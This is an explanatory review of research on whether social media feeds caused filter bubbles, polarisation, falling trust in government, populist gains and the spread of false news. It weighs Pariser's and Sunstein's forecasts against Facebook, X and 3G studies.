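When an interviewer asked Pariser whether personalised feeds would reinforce polarisation, he agreed, but he talked about people living with their own facts rather than hating each other. The prediction that such feeds would make people more extreme and hostile comes mostly from Sunstein.

Their combined forecast holds only if software chooses most of what people see, its choices remove opposing views, and the loss of those views makes people more extreme or more hostile. Someone who gave each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should have given the whole forecast only a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Neither writer gave a number or a date.

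### Does software choose what people see?

Pariser quoted Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, who expected that within three to five years a website not customised to its user would seem quaint. This was wrong for the web as a whole. Wikipedia, for example, still shows everyone the same article. The search example has not held up well either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles in Google's search results or YouTube's recommendations.

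The prediction that feeds would be personalised came true on social media. Facebook was already ranking posts in 2009, and Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed, ranked by software, in 2016. When Gauthier and colleagues surveyed active American users of X (Twitter's new name) in 2023, 76 per cent were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. TikTok goes further and fills its main feed mostly with videos from accounts the user doesn't follow.

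Software chooses most of what people see on social media, as Pariser expected, but it does not choose most of the news that most Americans see. Half of American adults get news on social media at least sometimes, and about a quarter call it their main source.

### Did opposing views disappear?

Three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, published the first large measurement in 2015. They studied American users who had stated their politics on their profiles, and measured how much news from the other political side remained at each step from everything on Facebook to what a person clicked on. According to *Measuring Online Social Bubbles* (2015), users' friend networks, Facebook's ranking and users' own clicks together cut such news by more than 25 per cent for conservatives and close to 50 per cent for liberals, compared with a random selection.

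Ranking accounted for a small part of this gap. It removed about 5 per cent of the opposing news that conservatives' friends had shared and 8 per cent for liberals. Most of the rest of the gap came from having like-minded friends. Critics pointed out that the study covered only the small minority of users who state their politics. They also noted that the researchers had stressed individual choice, even though ranking had cut more opposing news for liberals than their own clicking did. Measuring the gap against a random selection of news is also a strict standard, since people's friends and newspapers offline are not a random sample of the country either.

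*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covers all 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in 2020. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers classified pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. For the median user, 50.4 per cent of the feed came from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. News made up only 6.7 per cent of the median user's feed, and posts about politics 6.9 per cent.

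A companion study of political news, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), analysed data on 208 million American users. It measured segregation on an index from 0, when conservatives and liberals read exactly the same things, to 1, when they read nothing in common. Segregation was high in the news users could have seen, higher in the news Facebook showed them, and higher still in the news they clicked on or shared. A substantial set of news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, and no set of that size had an almost entirely liberal one.

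The rise in segregation after ranking, which seems to match Pariser's prediction, depends on whether one counts by website or by article. Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals all visit one news website, where the conservatives read only one article and the liberals read only another. The segregation index is 0 when counted by website, because both groups visit the same site, but 1 when counted by article. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, pointed out that González-Bailón and colleagues found a rise after ranking when they counted by website but not when they counted by article. They had themselves written that counting by website understates segregation.

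Messing had worked at Facebook and was defending a conclusion close to the one he had helped publish in 2015, but he is probably right about the counting. He was not lenient towards the company either. He thought segregation was even higher than website-level measurements showed, and he noted that Facebook's software recommends friends, pages and groups, so it may have shaped the supply of posts before ranking. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it did so.

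News links are also a narrow measure of political content. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that over 80 per cent of political content on Facebook came from sources that were not explicitly political, a category that includes both news outlets and pages with no political purpose.

The results from X are the hardest to reconcile with Pariser's forecast, because the algorithmic feed showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts. These made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds.

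Opposing views became scarce, though for most people they never disappeared. This was mainly because people's friends and chosen sources agree with them. Ranking added little to the scarcity and, on X, reduced it. Pariser roughly predicted the scarcity but was mostly wrong about its cause.

His second prediction, about content, has held up better. He thought feeds built on clicks would lose important but dull news, such as the war in Afghanistan, which few people would "like". The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) records his view that human editors were much better at knowing when readers needed such news. On X in 2023, posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of chronological feeds and 11 per cent of algorithmic ones, while entertainment and political activists had larger shares of the algorithmic feeds.

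### Hostility rose, but where and among whom?

Political scientists usually measure affective polarisation, the dislike of people who support the opposing party, with a "feeling thermometer". People rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the score is the gap between the two ratings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades. Social media cannot have started this rise, which began long before Facebook existed, but they could have kept it going.

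The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested that idea in 2017 by comparing age groups in American surveys. They combined eight measures of polarisation and found that it had risen more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people used the internet and social media far less. In a later study they followed affective polarisation in twelve rich countries over four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in the other six, including Britain, Japan and Germany, where people also use social media heavily.

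These comparisons make it unlikely that social media raise hostility wherever people use them. They don't rule out an effect in the United States, because Facebook could have made the young more hostile while cable television did the same to the old. Social media could also change how politicians and journalists behave, which would affect people who never log on.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 496 articles, which linked digital media with increasing polarisation, especially in established democracies. Most such articles report correlations, however, so the link may arise because people with strong political feelings spend more time online.

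Two experiments tested the opposite of a filter bubble by showing people more content from the other political side, and *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) notes that they got opposite results. In a Twitter experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other side, and the Republicans became more conservative. Ro'ee Levy had Facebook users subscribe to news outlets from the other side and found that they disliked the opposing party slightly less. If seeing opposing views can have either effect, a shortage of them will not reliably make people hostile.

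### Leaving Facebook, and changing it

The most direct test is to pay some people to leave a platform. Researchers have also changed the feeds of people who stayed, most ambitiously when outside academics worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 American election. The experiments below all assigned people at random.

| Experiment | Users | Length | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
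| Leaving Facebook, US 2018 | about 1,700 | four weeks | Lower on a broad index, but no significant change in hostility |
| Leaving Facebook, Bosnia 2019 | several hundred | about a week | More hostility towards other ethnic groups |
| Leaving Facebook, France 2022 | 2,246 | about three weeks | None |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram, US 2020 | 19,857 and 15,585 | six weeks | No significant change |
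| Chronological feed, US 2020 | about 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | three months | None detected |
| No reshared posts on Facebook, US 2020 | about 23,400 | three months | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, US 2020 | 23,377 | three months | None detected |
| No political adverts on Facebook or Instagram, US 2020 | 36,906 and 25,925 | six weeks | None detected |

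People usually cite the 2018 study as proof that Facebook polarises, but its polarisation index included how much news people saw from their own side, which is a possible cause of polarisation rather than a part of it. Messing noted that the result was no longer statistically significant without that item.

In a study in Bosnia, some people left Facebook during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. The researchers suspected that those who stayed saw expressions of regret from other ethnic groups, while those who left talked mostly with their own. People may therefore have had more contact with other ethnic groups on Facebook than off it.

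*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports the French study, which paid people €80 to leave Facebook around the time of the presidential election. The study found effects close to zero on hostility between parties, between left and right, and towards immigrants. When the researchers pooled their results with the three earlier deactivation studies, the average effect on polarisation was also centred on zero. People who left became slightly happier and knew less about political news. A weakness of the French result is that only a little over a third of those paid to leave said, midway through the study, that they were not checking their feed at all.

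All these studies recruited people who would leave Facebook for a modest payment, and their friends stayed on it. The studies cannot show what would happen if everyone left.

Of the Meta experiments, the one by Nyhan and colleagues comes closest to testing the filter bubble. For three months Facebook showed some participants fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what they saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for everyone else in the study. The share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, because most of the replacements came from sources in the middle. Participants became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained. The experiment had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, or in any of 272 subgroup comparisons. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard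 deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread).

Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that some people had proposed bringing back the chronological feed to reduce polarisation. Users who got it spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their attitudes did not change detectably. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) also reports no detectable effects of political adverts on knowledge or polarisation.

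### The case against the Meta studies

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presented the results as good news, stressing that they showed no detectable impact on polarisation. It quoted Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project for the public, to the same effect. Wagner was less happy with the research arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but the company owned the data and the systems and decided what outsiders could do with them.

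Kevin Munger argued in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that the design favoured null results. Researchers who test many outcomes at once normally require stronger evidence for each, to guard against chance results. In expensive experiments that nobody can repeat, this caution also hides small real effects, which suited Meta.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit untrustworthy news. Participants with the normal feed therefore had an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, so comparing it with a chronological feed showed less about the algorithm's usual effects than the published reports had suggested.

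The most damaging objection concerns the size of the experiments. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, compared their results with the growth of polarisation nationwide. The experiments implied effects below 0.03 standard deviations, while polarisation had grown by 1.1. If that growth took about forty years, it averaged just under 0.03 a year, so the experiments could barely have detected an effect as large as a full year's growth. Cunningham concluded that they were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially, though he thought there were other reasons to doubt that it had.

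Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They could not measure the effects of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, and they wrote that increasing it might have a bigger effect.

### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X let its users choose between a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and a ranked feed that could leave out some of those posts and add others from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover the 4,965 people who finished. Where the researchers could check people's browsers, 89 per cent were using their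 assigned feed.

This was in effect two experiments, because people started with different settings. Of the 4,965 people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and about half of them switched the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithm, and about half of them switched it off.

Switching on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. When the survey asked people to rank policy areas, issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up 42.5 per cent of the top choices of people who had switched it on and 37.8 per cent of those of people who had kept the chronological feed. The people who switched were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and their dislike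 of the other party did not change.

The 4.7-point figure is uncertain because it comes from the smaller group of 1,206 people. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. Republican issues made up 44.3 per cent of choices among those who switched it off and 43.3 per cent among those who kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. This group was three times larger, so its estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal of the 4.7-point shift.

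Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. They compared the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal ones 3 per cent more common. People who had switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Turning the algorithm off does not remove those accounts, so even in a chronological feed these people would have seen 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched.

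An experiment that removes a feed's ranking algorithm measures how much of the algorithm's influence fades within weeks. If none of it fades, the experiment will find no effect, however large the influence was. The Meta study of chronological feeds had this design, and most of its participants had been using Facebook for years, so its null result could not show that ranking had never changed anyone's politics.

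The X findings do not show that Facebook's ranking changed its users' politics. The services are different, and Facebook feeds in 2020 came mostly from friends, pages and groups that users had already chosen. People who had picked the chronological feed on X were also older, better educated and more interested in news than those who left the default alone. The researchers adjusted for this but acknowledged that unmeasured differences in personality could explain part of the asymmetry. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who said the findings complemented Meta's rather than contradicting them. He thought the algorithm had promoted whatever drew the most attention, which in that country and year happened to be conservative.

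This experiment only partly supports Pariser's forecast. A personalised feed changed people's political views, probably without their noticing, but it did so by adding posts that leaned one way, whereas he expected harm from hiding the other side. He and Sunstein also expected two camps to move apart. In the experiment, Republicans and independents seem to have moved right while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. Party loyalty did not change, but this may only be because the experiment was short. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

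### Better rankings, and a small improvement

If ranking can change opinions, a different ranking might reduce hostility. Stray and colleagues tested this on 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on computers, and a comparison group kept its normal feeds.

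With the five methods pooled, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about being friends with supporters of the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues equated with undoing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

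The result is only just statistically significant, and support for political violence and empathy for the other side did not change. About 62 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Far fewer people answered the last survey than the first, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed may not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

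Only two of the five methods had a significant effect when tested separately. One moved insults, threats and moral outrage down the feed and compassionate or thoughtful posts up. The other added articles from a politically balanced list of reliable news sources. The method that most directly addressed filter bubbles, showing people posts that broke their stereotypes of each party, did not have a significant effect. The differences between the methods are too small to be sure of, but angry posts may do more damage than missing viewpoints. An earlier experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues is consistent with this. They moved posts expressing hostility to the other party down people's feeds, and the thermometer gap narrowed by 2.1 points in ten days.

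### Would small effects add up?

Whether 0.027 matters depends on what happens to it after the first six months. Suppose a feed adds an effect *e* every half-year, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives into the next half-year. After *n* half-years the total is

*e* × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*),

or simply *n* × *e* if nothing fades (*r* = 1). With *e* = 0.027 and nothing fading, ten years would bring 0.54 standard deviations, about half of the growth in American polarisation that Cunningham cites. If half fades every six months, the total never gets beyond 0.054, however long the feed runs.

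Nobody has measured *r*, but there are some clues. Piccardi's effect after ten days was larger than Stray's after six months, which would be surprising if effects kept growing, though the two experiments changed feeds in different ways. Stray and colleagues think their effect had probably levelled off, because users generally adjust to a new ranking in about three months. That figure describes how people use a site, however, and attitudes may take longer to adjust. In the X experiment, people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, which suggests that some effects last. But the experiment ended after seven weeks, and changes in whom people follow last more easily than changes in what they think.

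Experiments on individuals also miss the effects of changing everybody's feed at once. Politicians and journalists might write differently if outrage no longer spread, and people who had become less hostile might share fewer hostile posts with their friends. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate such collective effects with a model of Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlapped more in every month, a change that a randomised experiment on a few thousand people could not detect. However, the model reproduced the actual changes in segregation only moderately well, and it covers who reposts whom but not how people feel about the other side.

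The prediction that people would become more hostile if they stopped seeing opposing views has failed every short test that comes close to it, but nobody has run a much longer one. Small, lasting effects could have produced a good part of the rise in American hostility since about 2010. They would not explain why hostility was already rising in the decades before, or why it fell in countries where just as many people had feeds.

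## Falling trust, populist parties and false news

The main worries about social media in democracies are now that they lower trust in elected governments, help populist parties (those claiming to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite) and spread false news. None of these was central to the famous forecasts of 2009 to 2013. Sunstein expected like-minded groups to grow more extreme, and Morozov expected propaganda, but mainly from dictators. The experts surveyed by Pew and Elon leaned towards optimism about trust, since 72 per cent of them thought online cooperation would make institutions more responsive.

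### Who came close

The British think tank Demos came close on populism. In *The new face of digital populism*, Bartlett, Birdwell and Littler (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 Facebook supporters of anti-immigration populist groups and observed that the rise of these groups had gone "hand-in-hand with the advent of social media". In a press release, reproduced by Wired-Gov as *Disillusionment with mainstream politics spurs online populist movements across Europe*, Demos warned that current measures "grossly underestimated" support for the groups.

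That warning proved right. Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German party founded after the report came out, finished second in the 2025 federal election. But Demos blamed the rise of populist parties on disillusionment with mainstream politics and did not predict that Facebook would cause it. Bartlett and colleagues also cautioned that they had surveyed only people they could find on Facebook.

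The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, came closer on false news. For its *Global Risks 2013* (2013), about 1,000 experts rated the likelihood of a list of dangers, including "massive digital misinformation", over the next ten years. The Forum called rumours that spread too fast for anyone to correct "digital wildfires". Its examples were panic selling of shares and panic evacuations, according to Computer Weekly's *Misuse of social media could wreak havoc, warns World Economic Forum* (2013).

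One digital wildfire had already happened in September 2012, when mobs attacked centuries-old Buddhist temples in southern Bangladesh, apparently after somebody tagged a Buddhist boy's Facebook profile in an offensive image (Siddiqi, 2013, *Stamping out digital wildfires*). More followed within the ten years. In India, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, and mobs killed more than two dozen people in 2017 and 2018. The Forum was right about the direction and the timing, but the size can't be scored because "massive" has no definition. The Forum was thinking of sudden panics, whereas after 2016 the main worry was that a steady supply of falsehoods would change how people vote.

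### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The broadest evidence on trust comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse the web freely and watch video on a phone. Worldwide, mobile broadband subscriptions rose from 0.04 per person in 2007 to 0.70 in 2018. 3G is not the same as social media, but by 2017 about 93 per cent of active social media users accessed it on mobile devices.

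Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with polls that Gallup took between 2008 and 2017. Gallup had asked 840,537 people in 116 countries whether they had confidence in their national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in the government. The economists worked out what share of the people in each of 2,232 regions lived within reach of 3G each year. They then estimated, in simplified form,

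confidence = *γ* × coverage + region effect + year effect + controls + error.

The region effect accounts for permanent differences between places, and the year effect accounts for anything that happened everywhere at once, such as a world recession. The controls include income, unemployment, and each person's age and education. After these adjustments, *γ* shows whether confidence fell further in places where coverage grew faster.

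Suppose coverage in one region rises from 10 to 60 per cent while confidence falls from 55 to 50 per cent. In another region, coverage rises from 10 to 20 per cent and confidence falls from 48 to 46 per cent. Coverage rises 40 points more in the first region than in the second, and confidence falls 3 points more, so going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points.

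In the average region, 39 per cent of people gained access to 3G over the decade, and this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 points, from an average of 51 per cent. That is equivalent to a fall of about 6.4 points in a region going from no coverage to full coverage. The share who thought their government corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

Confidence in government did not start falling before 3G arrived, as it might have if phone companies had built their networks first in places where people were already turning against it. The economists also used lightning to predict how fast coverage spread, as Manacorda and Tesei had done in Africa, and found a similar result. 3G had no effect on people's satisfaction with their own lives, or on their confidence in the local police, whose work they can judge for themselves. The slower 2G networks did not lower approval of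 the government either.

In countries that censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, even though it brought more people online there too. The fall was largest where the government controlled the press but left the internet open. In the eight least corrupt countries (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), 3G raised approval. The economists suggest that people compare what they read with what they already believed, and that citizens of these countries may learn how much worse things are elsewhere.

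They also tested whether people were learning about real corruption. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical increase in actual corruption incidents lowered by 2.9 percentage points the share of people who thought the government was clean. In regions with no 3G coverage, the share fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

This makes it hard to treat the loss of trust simply as damage. People who discover that their ministers are stealing ought to trust them less. But Guriev and colleagues had no data on how much of what people read was false, and their own cases include both exposés and false stories. In March 2017 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny put a film about Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev's wealth on YouTube. No television channel mentioned it, and Medvedev's approval fell by 10 points within a month. In Brazil the next year, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro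 spread false stories on WhatsApp. Many voters had phone plans that let them use WhatsApp for free but did not let them open a fact-checking site. FREE Network's *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) reports two online experiments that found populists' "alternative facts" highly persuasive.

### Populist votes in Europe

Guriev and colleagues then examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018, in which 3G coverage of the average district grew from 37 to 90 per cent of the population. They estimated that this growth reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Populist parties, which together averaged 26 per cent of the vote, gained 6.1 points, and both left-wing and right-wing populists benefited. Green parties and the rest of the non-populist opposition gained nothing. Populists in office lost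 votes, as other incumbents did.

Turnout also fell by about 2 points, so part of the populist gain came from other parties' supporters staying at home. As a share of all registered voters, the populist gain was 2.5 points.

The European result is less secure than the worldwide one. The lightning method does not work there, because lightning does little to slow network construction in rich countries. The same decade also brought the euro crisis, years of spending cuts and the arrival of more than a million refugees in 2015. The economists controlled for national unemployment, but their only measure of local prosperity was the brightness of each district at night in satellite images. Districts that lost factories while gaining phone masts could therefore distort the estimate.

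Guriev and colleagues found that across Europe as a whole, 3G had almost no effect on approval of the government, and only rural residents became less approving. It is therefore hard to argue that populists gained mainly because phones had reduced Europeans' trust. The researchers left the reason for the gains open. Voters may have been ready for populist messages at about the time 3G arrived, or short posts sent straight to voters may suit parties that attack the established media.

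Research on Italy gives the second explanation some support. According to Guriev and colleagues, Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found that before social media, broadband only reduced turnout, apparently because people spent their time on entertainment. From 2008 on, it helped the populist Five Star Movement.

### Twitter and Donald Trump

Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, found that Twitter reduced Donald Trump's vote, even though it was his preferred platform. This suggests that social media does not favour populists everywhere.

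Their method resembles the one used for VK, the Russian social network that spread from one university. In March 2007, a year after its launch, Twitter ran an advertising campaign at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas. Some counties happened to have more followers of the festival's account who joined Twitter that month, and those counties still had more Twitter users years later. The number of these early joiners in a county was unrelated to how it had voted in presidential elections as far back as 1924.

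The economists estimated that 10 per cent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.2 points in both 2016 and 2020. They found no clear effect on earlier presidential elections, or on Republicans running for Congress on the same day as Trump. Independents and moderates accounted for the change. One explanation is that most of what people read about Trump on Twitter was hostile. Among more than 460 million tweets about presidential candidates, those mentioning Trump were 70 per cent more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. Another explanation is that his own tweets put moderates off.

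Economists compare such effects using a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who change their vote among those a message reaches and could still win over. The rate was 8.6 per cent for Twitter's effect against Trump in 2016 and at most 10.7 per cent for 3G's effect in favour of populists in Europe. The two effects were similar in size but opposite in direction.

The American evidence is mixed. Fujiwara and colleagues cite unpublished work by Tiziano Rotesi, who studied basketball players with Twitter accounts who transferred between cities and found that social media had hurt the Democrats between 2008 and 2016. Twitter has also changed since Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In the feed experiment on X a year later, switching on the algorithm moved people's opinions to the right.

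A more recent experiment suggests that whom people follow matters more than the medium. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged many of them to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The strongest encouragement was fortnightly quizzes about the creators' videos that paid $20 for correct answers. People paid to follow progressive creators moved left on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations, and those assigned to openly political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris.

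People paid to follow creators who avoided politics moved to the right instead. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes led them to use social media more while conservative content was doing well. No group became more likely to vote or protest. The creators who mostly posted about other things, such as food or fashion, seem to have persuaded people more per political video, and their followers trusted them more.

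These results suggest that social media help whoever supplies the most persuasive content on a particular service at a particular time, rather than populists in general. In Europe in the 2010s that was often populist parties, but on American Twitter in 2016 it was not.

### How many people see false news?

After Trump won in 2016, many politicians and journalists blamed false news and Russian interference. Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, had reached as many as 126 million Americans. That figure is accurate, but Budak, Nyhan and colleagues point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that the posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, or about one item in 25,000.

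In their review of the research, published in *Nature*, they make the same point about false news in general. Around the 2016 election, 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites were to untrustworthy websites. When researchers counted television as well, such sites made up 0.1 per cent of what Americans watched and read. Yet Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

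Averages also hide how few people see most of it:

| Type of content | Who saw most of it | Their share of all exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts, 2016 | 1% of users | 70 |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 80 |
| Visits to untrustworthy websites, 2016 | The 20% of Americans with the most conservative news diets | 62 |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8 |
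| Vaccine-sceptical web content, 2016–19 | Under 1% of Americans | 85 |

In the Russian case, users in the top 1 per cent saw, on average, about 230 times as many of the tweets as other users. Most heavy consumers of such material already held strong views and went looking for it. Budak and colleagues conclude that users' demand matters more than algorithms. On YouTube in 2020, 0.4 per cent of recommendations led to extremist channels.

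This evidence has gaps. Researchers usually identify false news by website, so they miss false claims that people type into a post, forward on WhatsApp or hear from a politician on television. Budak and colleagues regard politicians and the mainstream press as major sources of falsehood. Almost all the measurements also come from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020 only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook spent combating misleading content went to countries outside the United States, and Budak and colleagues expect people in poorer countries to see more such content.

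A small group can also do damage even when average exposure is low. Very few Bangladeshis needed to see a Facebook image for a mob to burn temples. Budak and colleagues accept this, and recommend that companies and researchers measure exposure among the heaviest users as well as typical users.

Not everyone accepts the calmer view. Scientific American describes a vigorous dispute among researchers, including a commentary in *Nature* which argued that online misinformation is a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2025* (2025) reports that the World Economic Forum still ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most pressing risk for the next two years. The alarm has also done harm. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an article in a Harvard journal, notes that some governments have passed misinformation laws to silence journalists, and that more than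 120 journalists have been imprisoned or faced arrest under such laws since 2016.

### Did foreign campaigns change votes?

The best test of the Russian campaign linked people's Twitter feeds to their survey answers. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed nearly 1,500 Americans through the 2016 campaign and found no relationship between exposure to the Russian tweets and changes in attitudes or voting. The people who saw most of the tweets were mainly strong Republicans, who were unlikely to vote for Hillary Clinton anyway.

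This rules out mass persuasion by Russian tweets, but it can't settle whether Russia affected the result. Trump won through about 78,000 votes in three states, roughly 0.6 per cent of those cast there, and no survey of 1,500 people could detect a shift that small. The study also covered only Twitter, not Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which newspapers and television reported for weeks. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), Gregory Eady thought the campaign might still have done harm by persuading Americans that the meddling had worked.

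In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had unexpectedly come first. The court did not know how many votes the campaign had changed, and based its ruling on the manipulation and on undeclared campaign funding. Ten years earlier, Klaus Iohannis had won the presidency on an anti-corruption platform and credited his victory to Facebook.

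### Benefits and harms in 496 studies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022), which linked digital media to polarisation in established democracies, also covers trust, populism and false news. The researchers registered their method in advance and searched two large databases of academic articles. They found 3,509 articles, discarded most of them after reading titles and abstracts, and added 22 from earlier reviews, which left 496 published before mid-September 2021.

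From these they extracted 354 findings about the ten political outcomes that researchers had studied most. They marked each finding as good for democracy, bad for democracy or neither. More political participation counted as good, for example, and more hate speech as bad. Most findings on participation were good. Findings on political knowledge and the variety of news people saw were also mostly good, though less clearly. Most findings on trust, hate, polarisation, populism and exposure to misinformation were bad.

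Only 24 of the articles used methods that could show causation, such as field experiments or natural experiments like the one at South by Southwest. Their results mostly agreed with the rest. But the review recorded the direction of each effect and not its size, so a tiny effect counted as much as a large one. It also came out before the Meta experiments, which found no detectable effect on polarisation.

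Published studies may overstate both the good and the bad effects of social media. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found surprisingly few null results, possibly because researchers and journals tend not to publish them. Among studies of potentially beneficial outcomes, those that did not share their data reported 103 good effects and 33 bad ones, while those that did reported 19 good and 14 bad. Budak and colleagues are more doubtful about causes, and think questions about the total effect of social media on society are probably unanswerable, as they are for television.

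Most of the good effects appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the bad ones in Europe and the United States, with some in Russia. Part of this pattern comes from what researchers chose to study, which was mostly voting in established democracies and mostly protest elsewhere. The search found no causal study of political participation in the authoritarian states of Africa or the Middle East, the region that had inspired the boldest forecasts.

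Most people call it a harm when the internet lowers trust in an elected government, but many would call the same effect progress in a dictatorship. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues declined to classify some effects in autocracies for this reason. The 3G study found that where the internet was open, approval of the government fell by about the same amount whatever the country's level of democracy, so people may judge the same effect differently depending on the country.

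The optimists expected open communication to strengthen citizens against bad governments, and to some extent it did. But they mostly treated established democracies as already having the benefits, and researchers have found most of the harm in those countries.

The evidence does not fit the pessimists' forecasts well either. Morozov expected open networks to distract people and help dictators watch them, yet unrestricted access lowered trust in several authoritarian governments in Asia. His forecast holds up better where the state censors the internet, since 3G had no effect on government approval there. Sunstein and Pariser's main worry for democracies was that citizens would lose sight of other views. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that social media and search engines often widened the range of news people read, even though people's online friends tended to agree with them.

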